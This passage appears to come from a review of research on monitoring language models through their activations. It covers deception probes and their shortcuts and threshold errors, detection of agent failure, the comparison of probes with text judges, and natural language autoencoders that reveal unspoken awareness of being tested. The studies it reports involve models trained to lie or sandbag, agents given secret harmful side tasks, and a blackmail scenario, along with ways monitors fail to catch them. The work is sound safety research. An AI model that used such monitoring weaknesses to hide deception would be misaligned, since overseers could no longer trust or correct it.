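The best reply to the argument from shared blindness is that a model's activations may contain signs of an error even when its answer does not. The probes for security flaws in code worked on models whose own yes-or-no answers were no better than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found something similar with arithmetic. They measured how far a model's activations were from those in its successful runs and used the distance to detect confident wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.73 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.81 for a 32-billion-parameter one, and only 0.63 for a Mistral model. A monitor that relies on these signs will therefore still miss many errors.

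### Probes that learn a shortcut

A probe may learn to detect differences in topic, style or length instead of the intended property. For example, the high-stakes probe relied on the word "emergency".

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. A probe predicts the true bit from the activation just before the answer.

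| Who is asking | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either, and nothing in the training data would show which. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so

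AUROC for the true bit = 1 − AUROC for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters by rewarding its play in the game until it deceived rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, which means it almost always ranked the two values in the wrong order. The true bit was still in the activations, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on them. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

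In another test, two probes on Llama-3.1-8B were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but their AUROCs on the same conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. Still, the experiment shows that good results on familiar examples cannot reveal this kind of error.

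A developer can rule out a suspected shortcut by training on examples in which the shortcut and the target disagree. This works only if the developer has thought of the shortcut and can label such examples correctly.

#### Simple rules for spotting agent failures

Naagarajan and Streif show how much of a monitor's apparent skill can come from such regularities. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a run succeeded if the database was correct at the end. They tested whether monitors could detect that a run had failed and identify the step at which it went wrong.

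The table compares an activation monitor with a rule that always names the last step without reading anything. It shows how often each was right on the second task, for three sets of runs by Llama agents.

| Runs | Always the last step | Activation monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters, shop | 96% | 12% |
| 8 billion parameters, airline | 88% | 53% |
| 70 billion parameters, airline | 67% | 31% |

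The rule does well because of how the researchers labelled the failures. Most of the agents failed by giving up while the task was still possible, so no single step had ruined the run. In those cases, the researchers followed a convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up, which was usually the last step.

To find steps that had actually ruined a run, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agents' changes to the database and checked after each one whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step after which this was impossible, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. In the other 530 failures, the agent's mistake was to leave something undone, so a monitor that is supposed to step in before a fatal mistake would have nothing to prevent.

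Simple measures also detected failed runs fairly well. Step count had an AUROC of 0.716 and transcript length 0.640, compared with 0.787 for the activation monitor. After the researchers removed the part of the monitor's score that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.679. On a small set of failures without any tool error, it was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). The activations therefore contain some information about failure beyond length, but less than the original 0.787 suggests.

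Text monitors can depend on shortcuts even more than activation monitors do. One text monitor in the study measured how far a run's text was from that of successful runs. When the researchers changed the language model that played the customer, this monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The text monitor had apparently depended on how the original model wrote the customer's messages.

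### Who decides what counts as deception?

A probe for deception needs examples of deception, and researchers disagree about what counts. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This definition includes bluffing in poker but not a stick insect's resemblance to a twig. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may be reacting to the name without any aim of misleading her. The model would give the same answer whether or not it aimed to mislead her, so researchers have to test how it behaves when the circumstances change.

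The best-known probes of this kind come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and replicates the method. The training data pair statements of fact with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and omit the last five words of each statement. A linear probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of instruction from the activations of the last five remaining tokens. In use, it averages its scores over the model's reply.

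According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on more elaborate scenarios, including one where a model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception.

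Later work has questioned both the detection rate and the labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens from all the harmless replies, although the method called for one average score per reply. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on a set of role-playing prompts from 96% to 73.2%.

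Smith and colleagues question whether the insider-trading scenario contains deception. The prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may be playing a character in a story, with no intention of misleading anyone. A similar test from another dataset cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini's reply included stage directions for the agent's posture and facial expression, which suggests that it treated the prompt as fiction.

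A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. In the fictional scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. A lie detector should then not flag it, and a test that labelled it a lie would wrongly count that as an error.

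#### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried to obtain better labels by training 13 models with hidden behaviours and checking their written reasoning for signs of the relevant belief. One model treated every user as a woman. It used feminine word forms when asked to translate a message into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its reasoning before the denial stated that the user was female.

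On these trained models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, down from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. That probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

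The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt to make an ordinary model hide the user's gender, the follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably made it fail on the trained models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe performed at chance even on the prompted model, which suggests it does not generalise to this kind of lie.

A language model that judged both the reasoning and the answer did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the test favours a judge that reads reasoning, because the researchers had removed replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity here. To prove a model is lying, researchers must first detect the lie by some other method, so every test includes only lies that at least one method can detect.

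*Telling FIBS* avoids the question of intent by looking for statements the model believes are false. The study counts a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says so when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it in training. The researchers assembled 163,016 labelled conversations, half of which contain such falsehoods. In most of the falsehoods, the model contradicts something earlier in the conversation, for example by answering yes when a user asks whether its earlier false answer was accurate.

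The resulting probes did much better on models trained to lie. The researchers tested them on eight models, seven from Cooney and colleagues plus the Bird Labs model. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Larger and more varied training data can therefore overcome some of the earlier failures.

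But comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The test also kept only lies that a judge could recognise from the reasoning, so the circularity remains. Even a perfect detector of false statements would not catch a model that misleads people with true statements.

### Harm that depends on facts outside the conversation

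A model may receive everything a user writes and still lack the fact that makes a request harmful. Someone who asks how to find out when a neighbour is usually at home may be planning a surprise party or a burglary. A question about a chemical may be harmless by itself but belong to a set that a group has divided among different accounts.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same message and ten of them intend harm. A monitor that computes one score from the message must either flag everyone, raising 990 false alarms, or flag no one and miss all ten. Better training cannot change this because, as Gao points out, a fixed model's activations contain no information that its full input lacks.

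Whether an agent has succeeded can also depend on facts outside the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge whether the customer-service runs had failed. It called 99% of them failures, and its probabilities separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.433). Successful and failed runs could both end with the agent politely handing the customer over to a person, and the difference was in the database. The activation monitor did better than the judge, but checking the database directly would show whether a run had succeeded.

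An operator can therefore get around this limit by supplying the missing fact. The Bird Labs model's activations depended on whether the system prompt described the customer as enterprise or free-tier, so information in the context about a user can affect a probe. An operator could add a security company's verified permission to test a system in the same way. The information has to come from the operator because a probe may detect a user's claim to have permission but cannot tell whether it is true.

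### Does internal access add anything to reading the text?

The benefit of internal access depends largely on how much text the competing monitor can read. Cooney and colleagues compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, on lies the model had been prompted to tell. The judge could not see the prompt, but it could read the model's reasoning if there was any. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the 31 models they tested.

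| Monitored model | Writes out its reasoning? | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The judge clearly outperformed the probe when the models' reasoning was available. Without it, the judge's performance fell close to chance, while the probe did about as well as before. Cooney and colleagues did not instruct the models to conceal anything in their reasoning, and a model that learned to conceal things there would be harder for the judge to catch.

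*Telling FIBS* compares probes with text monitors that do not see the agent's reasoning. Its agents did ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs they were also told to secretly complete a harmful side task. On two benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. For the largest Qwen agent, the share of steps flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher with one probe than with a monitor built from Kimi K3.

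This comparison favours the probes because the text monitors could not read the agent's system prompt, whereas the activations came from a model that had received all its instructions. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from that extra text. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data and used a more specific follow-up question on one benchmark to avoid false alarms. It is clearer that the probes cost far less to run than the text monitors.

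A second experiment in *Telling FIBS* makes a stronger case for internal access. Two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had, so the same denial was a lie from one and honest from the other. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor that reads only the text has no basis for telling them apart. This does not contradict Gao's result, which assumes a single fixed model. Activations depend on a model's weights as well as its input, so they can contain evidence of how training changed the model even when the conversation does not.

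Results elsewhere are mixed. *Telling FIBS* cites several studies in which probes matched or outperformed text monitors, and one in which access to model internals did not help an agent audit models for hidden behaviour.

### Translating activations into words

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. The researchers, at Anthropic, train two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

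‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

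They also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In a run where the model neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned being tested, an explanation described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

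Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translated the activations of 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation into explanations, and counted the conversation as showing test awareness if at least one explanation did. More than 5% of conversations showed test awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a common programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

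Flagging a conversation when any one of 50 explanations indicates a test makes false positives more likely. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly indicating a test, about 5% of conversations would be flagged by mistake. The low rate of flags in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes were rare, although explanations could err at a different rate in tests than in ordinary use.

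Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of that belief changed when it should. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look more like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

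These checks support the conclusion that the activations contain signs of test awareness that are absent from the model's replies, but they do not show that a text monitor would miss that awareness. A reader who saw the whole prompt might also recognise an artificial scenario, and the researchers acknowledge that asking the model whether it was being tested might work too. They prefer to read the activations because a question could lead the model to a conclusion it had not already reached, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

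The explanations can also be wrong. They often contain invented details about the conversation, which a reader can check against the text, but similar errors about the model's internal state would be much harder to detect. On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly mentioned it, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

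The method has also helped with auditing. Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model trained to pursue a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% with only other tools. But the method produces hundreds of tokens for every activation, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that linear probes might also detect unspoken test awareness, and those would use so little compute that they could run on every conversation.
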